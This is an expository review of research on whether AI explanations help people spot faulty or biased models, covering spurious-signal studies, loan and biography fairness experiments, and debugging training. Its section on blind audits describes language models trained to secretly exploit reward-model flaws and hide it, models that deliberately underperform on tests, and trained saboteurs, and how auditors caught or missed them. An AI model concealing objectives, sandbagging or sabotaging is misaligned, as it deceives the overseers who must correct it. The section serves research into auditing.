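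If the warning did help people who had concept scores, it may have done so because the fault can appear by name on a concept chart. The published charts for the hand X-rays have a bar for the tag next to the bars for finger joints and the wrist. Someone who knows that tags are a problem can easily read a high bar for "tag", but a highlighted patch in a photograph needs interpretation. However, the method only scores concepts that somebody has chosen to test, so the charts include the tag only because the researchers already suspected it.

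### What there is to see

The researchers also compared the explanations directly, without participants. For feature attributions, they used a standard index of how similar two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the dog-breed models with SmoothGrad, the attribution method from the user study:

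| Measure | What it compares | A high score means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | The map exposes the fault | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and sound models' maps of an ordinary image | The map gives no hint of the fault | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | The faulty and sound models' maps of an image with the signal | A sound model can look faulty | 0.64 | 0.56 |

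An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag, and checks an image that has one, is doing known-signal detection. She can see that the map highlights the tag. If the signal is a blur, she can't detect it from the map even if she knows about it.

There is cause for concern when an engineer who suspects no fault looks at ordinary images. If a photograph has no tag, even a completely accurate map can't highlight one. She could study a hundred such maps carefully and never learn of the fault. A bonus, a delay or a stern instruction to pay attention wouldn't help her, because the problem is which images she is looking at.

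Concept scores have the same limitation. In the hand X-ray task, faulty and sound models did not differ significantly in how they ranked ordinary concepts such as the finger joints. The fault showed up only when the tag itself was one of the concepts. A method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

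The attribution maps fit this account less neatly. A similarity of 0.41 is fairly weak on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' maps of ordinary dogs did look different. This difference may not help an engineer who has no sound version of the model to compare with. Two sound models might also differ by just as much. The researchers trained five models of each kind, but the measure doesn't compare sound models with each other.

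False alarms could explain why the warning made no difference to people with attribution maps. When a photograph had a tag, the sound model's map was almost as close to the ideal "only the tag" map (0.73) as the faulty model's was (0.76), so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a model relies on the tag. But warned people still gave the sound model a median rating of 4, so they can't have been rejecting every model whose map highlighted a tag.

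Training examples can make a faulty model look better. If the model relies on the tag, the most influential training images will tend to be other tagged images, which all belong to the same class. One common quality check counts how many of the most influential images share the class of the image being explained. A faulty model can do well on this check because of its fault, which the researchers call "illusory confidence".

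### A reply with a trained detector

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three measures are hard to interpret. They invented two heat maps for a model that distinguishes hearts from ovals, one highlighting exactly what an ideal explanation should and the other showing random noise. The known-signal score was 1.00 for the ideal map and 0.97 for the noise, and the cause-for-concern score was 0.99 for the ideal map and 1.00 for the noise. Because these scores barely differ between a perfect explanation and a useless one, they are weak support for any claim about real explanations.

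Their alternative is to train a second program to classify a model as faulty or sound from its explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the program on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The program was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps of flat shapes, depending on the signal, and at least 98% of the time with heat maps of three-dimensional shapes, even for images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class the fault didn't involve. So explanations of ordinary images can differ systematically between faulty and sound models. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see these differences, but they base this on looking at the maps and had no human participants.

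This doesn't quite solve the engineer's problem, because the program was trained on 140 models labelled by whether they had this particular fault. Those labels gave it much more information than a warning would. The experiment shows that the explanations contain the information needed to detect the fault, but not that anyone could find it without first knowing about the fault.

### When the engineer has a suspect

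Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to confirm a suspected signal by choosing an image that contains it and explaining the output it favours. Participants in the user study had to use the material they were given. A warning may be more useful in real work, where engineers can use it to decide which images to look at.

An engineer who already suspects a particular fault may not need an explanation. If she suspects that the model relies on the tag, she can paste it onto a few hundred images and count how many answers change, which is how the researchers calculated the spurious score. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting faults that nobody had thought of, but they did worst at this.

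The same check would work for Dana's bank. If the bank suspects that part-time work counts for too much, it can change that one entry in a thousand files and see how many predictions flip. The result is harder to interpret, though, because part-time work may really affect whether someone can repay, whereas a hospital tag has nothing to do with arthritis. Warning people about bias against a social group is therefore more complicated than warning them about a hospital tag.

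### An obvious fault and a general warning

People can sometimes spot a fault without being told what to look for if it is obvious enough. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for classifying animals. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of attribution map, then rated whether the company should sell the model. For a model that relied on the background, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 out of 5, depending on the kind of map. For a sound model, they were 4, 4 and 3.

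With every kind of map, most people said the faulty model's map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. People rejected a model that had learned from wrongly labelled photographs much more firmly (medians of 1, 2 and 1), but they judged it mostly by its predictions rather than its maps.

In 2022, unwarned people with explanations gave the faulty model a median of 3. The background model's median was lower than that with two of the three kinds of map and the same with the third. A background takes up much more of a photograph than a tag does, so a map that highlights it may look wrong to anyone who expects the model to rely on the dog. The studies also differed in other ways, including the role of quality tester, so the comparison is only suggestive.

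A general warning may not be enough for people to notice a fault, even when it is clearly visible. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) had 59 people evaluate a simulated AI that judged from images whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. The AI explained each judgement by showing five other images that it treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original image, this implied that the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

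Everyone first watched a video of about five minutes. It explained that such images can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI will work in new situations. Its example was an AI that recognises dogs.

Participants didn't apply the video's lesson to the railway. On a 100-point scale, they rated the AI 55.0 on average when the background was repeated and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not significant. Only five people rated it at least 5 points higher with varied backgrounds, as the video implied they should. Fourteen rated it at least 5 points higher with repeated backgrounds, and the other 40 gave ratings less than 5 points apart. When the five images showed the person at the wrong distance from the tracks, people rated the AI more favourably if the background was the same.

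Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of whether each feature mattered for safety, rather than what the AI was relying on, and ignored the background because it didn't matter for safety. Everyone saw the video, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. A warning that named the background might have worked better, but the researchers doubt it would fully solve the problem. A real AI might rely on something less obvious, such as sunny weather, and people would have trouble noticing what the images had in common.

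### Blind audits of language models

Some auditors have a general warning rather than a specific one or none: they know that a model may have a hidden fault, but not what it is. Researchers have recreated this situation with blind audits, in which one team builds models with hidden faults and another investigates them. The auditors can usually run their own tests, so they aren't limited to reading explanations.

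In 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, had four human teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit their supposed flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. A user might notice odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes that don't call for it, without guessing what connects them.

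Some of the tools used on this model made it generate text outside its usual role. Having it write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of attempts, and having it continue a text about an AI assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. The original work also included an audit with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

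Sheshadri and colleagues then built a similar model from Llama 3.3, a language model anyone can download. Both conversational tools failed on it. An automated questioner almost never got the model to admit its objective, even when the researchers told the questioner what the objective was. But knowing the flaws let the researchers test for them directly, as with the hospital tag. They wrote 100 prompts for each flaw and measured how often the model exploited it.

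They also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the flaws. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms. Someone who didn't know the objective could easily have overlooked it, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team of auditors.

The 2025 exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would wrongly call a model faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include them. A team of three or four people received five language models and knew to look for ones that deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Two had this fault. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

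After up to 160 hours of combined work, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the faulty models and judged all three harmless ones to be faulty. In a second round, they could train the models further, and they classified two correctly. People who know what kind of fault to look for may see it in anything unusual, and a study without harmless models would not reveal this.

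An audit at Anthropic in January 2026 went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked one auditor to decide which of five models they had trained to sabotage the company's work. He classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three trained to sabotage and below 50% for each of the two harmless models.

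The auditor knew what kind of fault to look for in both audits, so that can't explain the difference in results. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide what they were doing, whereas the other auditors faced opponents who were trying to fool them. The successful audit also depended on one person, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

The auditor had help from an automated agent, which had tested the models in about 2,100 conversations and written a report on each model. Those reports and the average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent's notes on individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but this evidence got lost when the agent summarised thousands of them. The auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Some newer audits leave the whole investigation to an agent. Sheshadri,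 Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found that tools that did well in standalone tests often failed to improve an agent's audits, much as explanations that do well in simulation tasks may not improve decisions.

Only one of these projects varied how much the auditors knew. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave a team pairs of models, one sound and one faulty, and increasingly strong hints. In the first round, the faulty models had learned to classify any image with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The best method measured how easily small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could fool each model. It identified the faulty model 82% of the time without a hint, and 100% of the time once the team knew that the faulty model's training data contained too many trucks.

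The same hint didn't help with a method that added random noise to the images, which scored 58% without the hint and 54% with it. Even with the method that reached 100%, the auditors could tell which model was faulty but not that the triangle triggered the fault.

Hints seemed to matter more with language models, though not always. The team recovered one model's hidden instructions without hints. But they needed very strong hints to discover that another model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, and standard tests had shown nothing useful. The hints weren't randomly assigned, and the same team worked through all the rounds, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or trying more methods.

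## Loan decisions before and after gender bias is mentioned

Gender, unlike a hospital tag, may help a model match the records it learned from. A lender's records may show that women repay late more often, but US law forbids lenders to consider gender. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice this kind of bias in a loan model and whether they correct for it.

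They analysed the responses of 350 people in the United States. Each participant judged ten applicants for small loans with an AI's help, then learned that the AI was biased, then judged ten more. For each applicant, participants saw the loan's size and purpose, the applicant's occupation, employment status and state, and the AI's prediction of whether the applicant would repay on time. Participants then gave their own prediction on a five-point scale. Of the 350, 206 also saw a feature attribution much like Dana's chart, which appeared automatically, so they could not decline it.

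Most of the data came from real loans, but the researchers invented the borrowers' genders, assigning them so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. A model trained on these records learned to favour men.

For 119 participants, who saw each applicant's gender, the bias was direct, meaning that the model used the protected feature itself. For the other 231, the bias was indirect. The model was given each applicant's university but not their gender, and it counted attendance at a women's college against an applicant. University was therefore a proxy feature, as part-time work may be in Dana's chart. All the universities were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so prestige was not a good reason to prefer one to another.

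### Demographic parity

Goyal and colleagues judged the fairness of decisions by demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates for different groups. They expressed it as a ratio:

parity = share of women approved ÷ share of men approved

Participants "approved" a loan by predicting that it would be repaid on time. Parity is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men, so a parity of 1 means equal rates. In each round of ten, the AI approved two of the five women and three of the five men, giving a parity of 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, a parity below 0.8 counts as evidence of discrimination.

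Because there are so few applicants, a single decision changes the ratio a lot. A participant who follows the AI except for approving one more woman gets a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.60 = 1. An average change of 0.10 therefore corresponds to roughly one extra woman approved for every three participants.

Parity does not depend on who repays. A participant could also reach a ratio of 1 by rejecting one more man (0.40 ÷ 0.40). Because women in these records had repaid on time less often than men, equal approval rates tend to lower accuracy as the researchers measured it.

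### What participants learned between the rounds

The instructions for the first ten applicants didn't mention fairness. Afterwards, a questionnaire asked participants how much they agreed that the AI was "fair across different genders". It also asked why they had disagreed with the AI's predictions, with unfairness as one of the possible answers.

Participants then received the disclosure. They all read about the four-fifths rule and learned that the AI had broken it by approving 40% of the women and 60% of the men. About half of the people in the indirect-bias groups also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest of those groups read only that an AI can discriminate through proxies, for example when a hiring system uses zip codes as a stand-in for race. Participants then judged ten more applicants and answered the questionnaire again.

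### When the AI used gender

This table gives the estimated effects for direct bias. "Explanations alone" compares people with and without charts in the first round. The two disclosure rows compare the same people before and after the disclosure. The last row compares people who had neither a chart nor a disclosure with people who had both. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < 0.0175, corrected for multiple tests).

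| Comparison | Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | Gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | −0.89* | +33 points* | −0.13* |
| Disclosure, without explanations | −0.29 | +10 points | +0.09 |
| Disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 | +7 points | +0.09 |
| Both, compared with neither | −1.01* | +47 points* | +0.01 |

Explanations alone made people much more likely to see the AI as unfair, but their own decisions became less fair. Their approval rate for women fell by 13 percentage points, while the 4-point fall for men was not significant.

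Telling people about the bias without showing them explanations had no significant effect. With explanations, the disclosure significantly raised the approval rate for women, by 8 points, but the change in parity was not significant (p = 0.046). The estimated gain in parity was the same with and without explanations. Fairness ratings hardly changed among people with explanations, probably because they had already seen that the AI used gender.

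### When the AI used the university

| Comparison | Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | Gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | +0.11 | −3 points | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, without explanations | −0.21 | +4 points | +0.04 |
| Bias and college chart disclosed, without explanations | −0.42* | +16 points* | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | −0.43* | +3 points | +0.10* |
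| Bias and college chart disclosed, with explanations | −0.66* | +22 points* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | −0.27* | −4 points | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | −0.46* | +15 points* | +0.03 |

Here explanations alone didn't help people notice the AI's bias against women, but they still lowered parity, as the approval rate for women fell by 7 percentage points. They also made the AI seem more predictable, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale.

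Among people without explanations, disclosing the bias alone again had no significant effect. Adding the college chart made them more aware of the unfairness, but parity didn't improve significantly. They also approved more of the applicants who were likely to repay late, and their measured accuracy fell by about 2 points. Only people with explanations improved significantly in both awareness and parity. After the full disclosure, they approved 10 points more women, or one extra woman for every two participants, and their measured accuracy also fell by about 2 points.

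Goyal and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor disclosures are enough on their own. I think the evidence for combining them is weaker than it looks. People with explanations had started 0.10 lower on parity, so much of their 0.16 gain made up for the drop the explanations had caused. They ended up only 0.03 higher than people who had neither explanations nor a disclosure, which is not a significant difference. People who received the full disclosure without explanations gained 0.06.

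The difference between the gains of 0.16 and 0.06 could also be due to chance, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The groups without explanations were smaller (45 and 48 people, versus 69 in each group with explanations), so their gains were less likely to reach statistical significance.

The researchers' practical advice is more cautious than their conclusion. They suggest that lenders already planning to show explanations consider adding disclosures, but they don't recommend combining the two as a way to make decisions fairer.

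### Noticing bias without correcting it

People who could see that the AI was unfair to women approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest this happened because explanations help people rationalise the AI's decision instead of challenging it.

Some participants' written reasons fit this. People with explanations tended to adopt the AI's assessment of the colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and another accepted a mixed college because it was "listed as a good one". People without explanations used their own impressions, which sometimes contradicted the AI. One called a mixed college "not a particularly prestigious university", although the AI counted it in the applicant's favour.

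But explanations may simply have made people agree with the AI more often, regardless of the applicant's gender. Suppose the AI approves 40% of women and 60% of men, while people without explanations approve 60% of both. If explanations make people follow the AI more closely, their approval rate for women will fall towards 40%, while their rate for men will stay at 60%. Parity will then fall even if nobody has found an excuse for treating women worse. The actual changes, a large fall for women and little or none for men, are compatible with this.

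The timing of the questionnaire may also have contributed. Participants answered it after making all ten decisions, so some may not have thought about the gender bar until a question about gender reminded them of it, when they could no longer change their decisions.

Others clearly thought about gender bias before it was mentioned. In the first round, people with explanations often wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to approve her or choose "neutral". So people who noticed the bias early may have corrected for it while others followed the AI. Comparing the two groups' decisions would help test this.

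Even participants who want to correct the bias may not know how, because it shows up in approval rates across many applicants, and they see and judge applicants one at a time. A participant who knows that the AI rejects too many women still has to choose which of the three rejected women to approve.

People can use a chart to correct for the bias by leaving out the biased bar and adding up the rest. Suppose a woman's chart gives her +3 for her occupation, +1 for her employment status, −2 for the size of the loan and −3 for her gender. The total is −1, so the AI predicts late repayment, but without gender it would be +2. This is only approximate, because the model also used nine inputs that participants couldn't see. Even after being told about the bias, some participants accepted predictions of late repayment because the negative bars outweighed the positive ones, although leaving out the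 biased bar would have reversed the balance. When the bias was indirect, participants also had to remember which colleges were for women, and some struggled to.

Some participants knew about the bias and accepted it. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". The task may have encouraged this attitude, because participants had to predict whether the applicant would repay on time, not decide whether she should get the loan. Someone might think, correctly for these records, that gender helps to predict repayment, answer accordingly, and still consider it unfair to base loans on gender.

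The scoring may have hidden some attempts to resist the bias. After the full disclosure, many participants acknowledged the bias but chose "neutral", and the researchers counted neutral answers as agreement with the AI.

### How much the disclosure explains

Every group received a disclosure between the first and second rounds. By the second round, participants had also practiced the task and answered questions about fairness between genders in the questionnaire. Either could have changed their decisions even without a disclosure.

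The disclosure included facts about the AI's approval rates and a statement that decision makers "should follow the 80% rule". It also made fairness part of a job that had previously been about predicting repayment, but it included no explanation of what the chart was for. If people read the chart differently afterwards, it might have been because they had a new purpose or because they now knew what was wrong with the AI.

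Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. They read a rule, answered a question that checked whether they knew the AI had broken it, and then judged ten more people. The lower fairness ratings are particularly hard to interpret, because anyone who believed the disclosure had a reason to call the AI unfair, whatever they had noticed. A wish to please the researchers doesn't readily explain why parity rose significantly only among people with explanations, but that contrast may be due to chance.

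The college chart provides a cleaner comparison, because people with and without it were both in their second round. Among people with explanations, the share citing unfairness rose by 22 points for those who saw the chart and by 3 points for those who didn't. By a rough calculation, this difference is too large to be chance, but the difference in parity (+0.16, compared with +0.10) could be chance. Knowing which colleges were for women helped people recognise the unfairness, but whether it changed their decisions is less clear.

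Every participant worked with a biased AI, so the results can't show whether explanations and disclosures help people tell a biased model from a fair one or just make them suspicious of both.

### Gendered words in a biography

In a different task, seeing that an AI relied on gender had the opposite effect on decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Each correct answer earned a 5 pence bonus. The results below come from the final version of the paper, published in 2024.

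An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It mislabeled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw no explanations, the second saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the third saw highlighted gendered words, such as pronouns or "husband". All three groups saw the same recommendations. There was no disclosure, and the questions about fairness came after the last decision.

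People who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among people who saw the job-related words. They were also more likely to override its recommendations, whether the AI was right or wrong. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary for the University of Texas, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy was 58.0% with gendered words, 56.9% with job-related words and 59.5% without explanations, and these differences were not significant. The AI alone was right about 8 of the 14 biographies, or 57%.

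Even so, the errors became more evenly distributed between women and men. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men professors. Among people who saw the gendered words, this gap shrank from about 19 points to 9.7, because they became more willing to call a woman a professor and a man a teacher. The gap can shrink this way without better judgement. For example, if the error rate fell from 41% to 36% for women and rose from 22% to 27% for men, the gap would drop from 19 points to 9, but with equal numbers of women and men, the total number of errors would stay the same.

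Goyal and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, say some of these overrides harmed fairness. In the final version, overriding the AI made some individual answers worse, but the gaps between women and men narrowed overall. Whether that is fairer depends on whether fairness means equal error rates or fewer people wrongly classified.

Highlighting the job-related words widened the gaps. The reasons looked sensible, so people became more willing to accept the AI's stereotyped mistakes. Similarly, in the loan study, when the bias was indirect, explanations that gave no obvious sign of gender led people to approve fewer women.

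Explanations that do reveal the use of gender led people to favour women more in the biography study and less in the loan study. This may be because the AI's recommendation about a biography was based only on gendered words, so someone who dismissed those words had no other reason to agree with it. On the loan chart, gender was one of six bars. One participant who defended a prediction of late repayment wrote that the "negatives aside from gender still point towards being late". The biographies also contained evidence that people could check. But this is a guess, because the studies also differed in their pay, tasks and measures of fairness.

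A 2023 experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding in rental housing markets is more consistent with the loan study. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, explanations led participants to make less fair decisions, even after they lost access to the AI.

### Later evidence

No direct replication of the loan study appears to have been published. The closest later test is *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 people decided whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias between ethnic groups. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each input contributed to it, so it was a disclosure as well as an explanation. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers and balanced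 the recommendations so that they gave no useful information about who would reoffend.

Daish and colleagues report that people made fairer decisions with the charts. They measured the gap between how each participant treated Black and white candidates, regardless of which group the participant favored. But participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. In the 8 decisions made alone, there were only four candidates from each group, so a single different answer changes the gap by 25 points, and even someone who decides at random will usually seem biased. These chance gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows.

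The table compares the reported gaps in parole denials with the gaps that would be expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

| | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16) | With AI and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gap | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap expected from coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

The match is so close that the number of decisions could account for the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but that is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss figures. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would fix the problem. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

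Evidence is mixed on whether people correct a biased AI without being told about the bias. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were just as likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched for themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone. Those recruiters weren't reviewing the AI's advice, which may be why its bias had less influence on them. Neither study tested explanations.

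When bias is indirect, a better explanation might make a separate disclosure unnecessary. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a method for identifying which inputs act as unjustified proxies in a particular decision. On a loan chart, for example, the university bar could be labeled as a proxy for gender. Sonna and Grastien demonstrate the method on German credit data, but it is an open question whether such labels would change anyone's decisions.

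People can often find a disadvantaged group when explicitly asked to. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four measures of fairness for a system that matches people with jobs. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better. But the median score on a test of how well they understood the dashboard was only 43%, and people who felt they understood it didn't necessarily score higher. Participants made no decisions about candidates, so the study doesn't show whether they could have corrected the bias they found.

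## Asking users to look for the AI's faults

Participants in the loan study had to predict repayment, so noticing bias was incidental. Other researchers have asked people to look for an AI's faults. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) used this task as training in *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, hoping that people who had examined an AI's mistakes would learn when to follow or ignore its advice.

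### Practice at finding mistakes

In the experiment, run from Delft University of Technology, 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The AI's answer came with a feature attribution highlighting the ten words that had influenced it most. Participants judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and earned 5 pence for each correct decision on top of a flat £3.80. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set of ten, but participants didn't know this.

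In the training, 177 participants "debugged" eight more reviews. They decided whether the AI was right and recoloured any highlighted words they thought it had misjudged. They then learned whether the AI had been right and which highlights they should have changed. For example, the AI had counted the word "Hotel" as a sign of deception, and participants learned that it is usually neutral. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way and got no feedback. The training therefore gave the 177 new information about the AI as well as a new task.

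The AI was right about four of the eight training reviews and wrong about the other four. One group saw the reviews with correct answers and helpful highlights first and those with wrong answers and unhelpful highlights last, another group saw the reverse order, and a third saw the reviews in random order.

| | All trained, before | All trained, after | Worst first, before | Worst first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
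| Final answer was correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 68% | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| Switched when the AI was right | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

People relied on the AI less after the training, but not more appropriately. They took less of its good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice. In a master's thesis with the same title, Bharos (2022) reports that the overall fall in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but most of the other changes were not.

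He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early left people with a bad first impression, which made them trust all of its advice less. Seeing errors plausibly makes people less willing to use an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who had seen an AI tool make one error bid an average of 27 cents to use it, compared with 24 after three errors and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

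But the Delft experiment provides little evidence for this account. The order of the training reviews had no significant effect, and scores on a trust questionnaire barely fell. Trained participants thought the AI had been right on 6.0 of the first ten reviews and 5.9 of the last ten.

The training may not have caused the decline. The before-and-after comparison leaves out the 57 people who had no training. When He and colleagues compared the changes across all four groups, they found no significant differences. The session took an average of 51 minutes instead of the planned 30, so people may have done worse at the end because they were tired.

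The training may also have addressed the wrong problem. It was meant to teach participants that the AI makes mistakes, but they already underestimated the AI and needed to follow it more. They would have scored 80% by accepting all of its answers. The training also exaggerated how often the AI makes mistakes, because the AI was wrong about half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the others.

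### Becoming warier or more discerning

A person who starts rejecting more of an AI's wrong answers may have become better at spotting them, or may just be rejecting more answers overall. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend it for studying how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

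Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects, and F the share of right outputs that they reject. In the form given in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before rejecting an output, so a warier person has a lower c.

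Consider again the invented loan officer who handles 100 applications with an AI that is right about 80 of them. The table shows her original results and two ways they might change:

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally | 8 | 8 | 80 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Warier | 12 | 18 | 74 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| More discerning | 12 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

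Her overreliance falls from 60% to 40% in both cases, so a study that measured only overreliance would count both as successes. But she makes six fewer correct decisions with wariness and four more with better discrimination. Wariness can still be worthwhile. It leads her to reject four more wrong outputs and ten more right ones, which is a net benefit if accepting a wrong output does more than 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

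The same distinction helps with the Delft results. Let a be the share of the AI's right answers that people ended up agreeing with, and b the share of its wrong answers. Because the AI was right about exactly eight reviews in ten:

agreement = 0.8a + 0.2b

accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − b)

Solving these with the published averages for all trained participants gives a = 72% and b = 53% before the training, and a = 68% and b = 58% after it. Rounding could explain the rise in b, but b can't have fallen. A general loss of trust should have made people reject more wrong answers as well as more right ones, so these figures don't fit the explanation based on first impressions very well.

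People can also become more willing to follow an AI's advice without getting worse at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared an AI's overall advice with a version that broke the advice down by type of input and added explanations. With the fuller version, people followed 77.4% of the correct advice instead of 67.8%, but they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice instead of 43.8%. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, although people were no better at telling good advice from bad.

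Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift among 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. An AI's recommendations made people more willing to decide that the theme was present, and the estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and information about uncertainty. Overall accuracy and sensitivity (how well people detected themes, not the AI's mistakes) did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence to decide that the theme was present as people who had no AI.

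### Correcting the AI's explanations

People may do better at finding faults when they can check an explanation directly. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs that each contained a face, with a box that supposedly showed where an AI had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In practice, people make such corrections to help retrain a model, but the AI here was fictitious.

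In the first experiment, 60% of the AI's boxes were in the right place. Participants' final boxes overlapped the AI's by an average of 80% when the AI's box was right and 18% when it was wrong. Some of that 18% was unavoidable, because many of the wrong boxes covered part of the face. Participants were clearly telling good boxes from bad ones without any feedback.

The researchers also varied whether most of the AI's mistakes came early or late. The only clear effect was on hard photographs with wrong boxes, where the overlap was 19% when most mistakes came early and 24% when most came late. The two groups gave nearly identical ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness. In the second experiment, participants believed that the AI had been updated between two sessions, and its accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it in the second. First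 impressions probably matter less than He and colleagues suggest, at least when people can see for themselves whether the AI is right.

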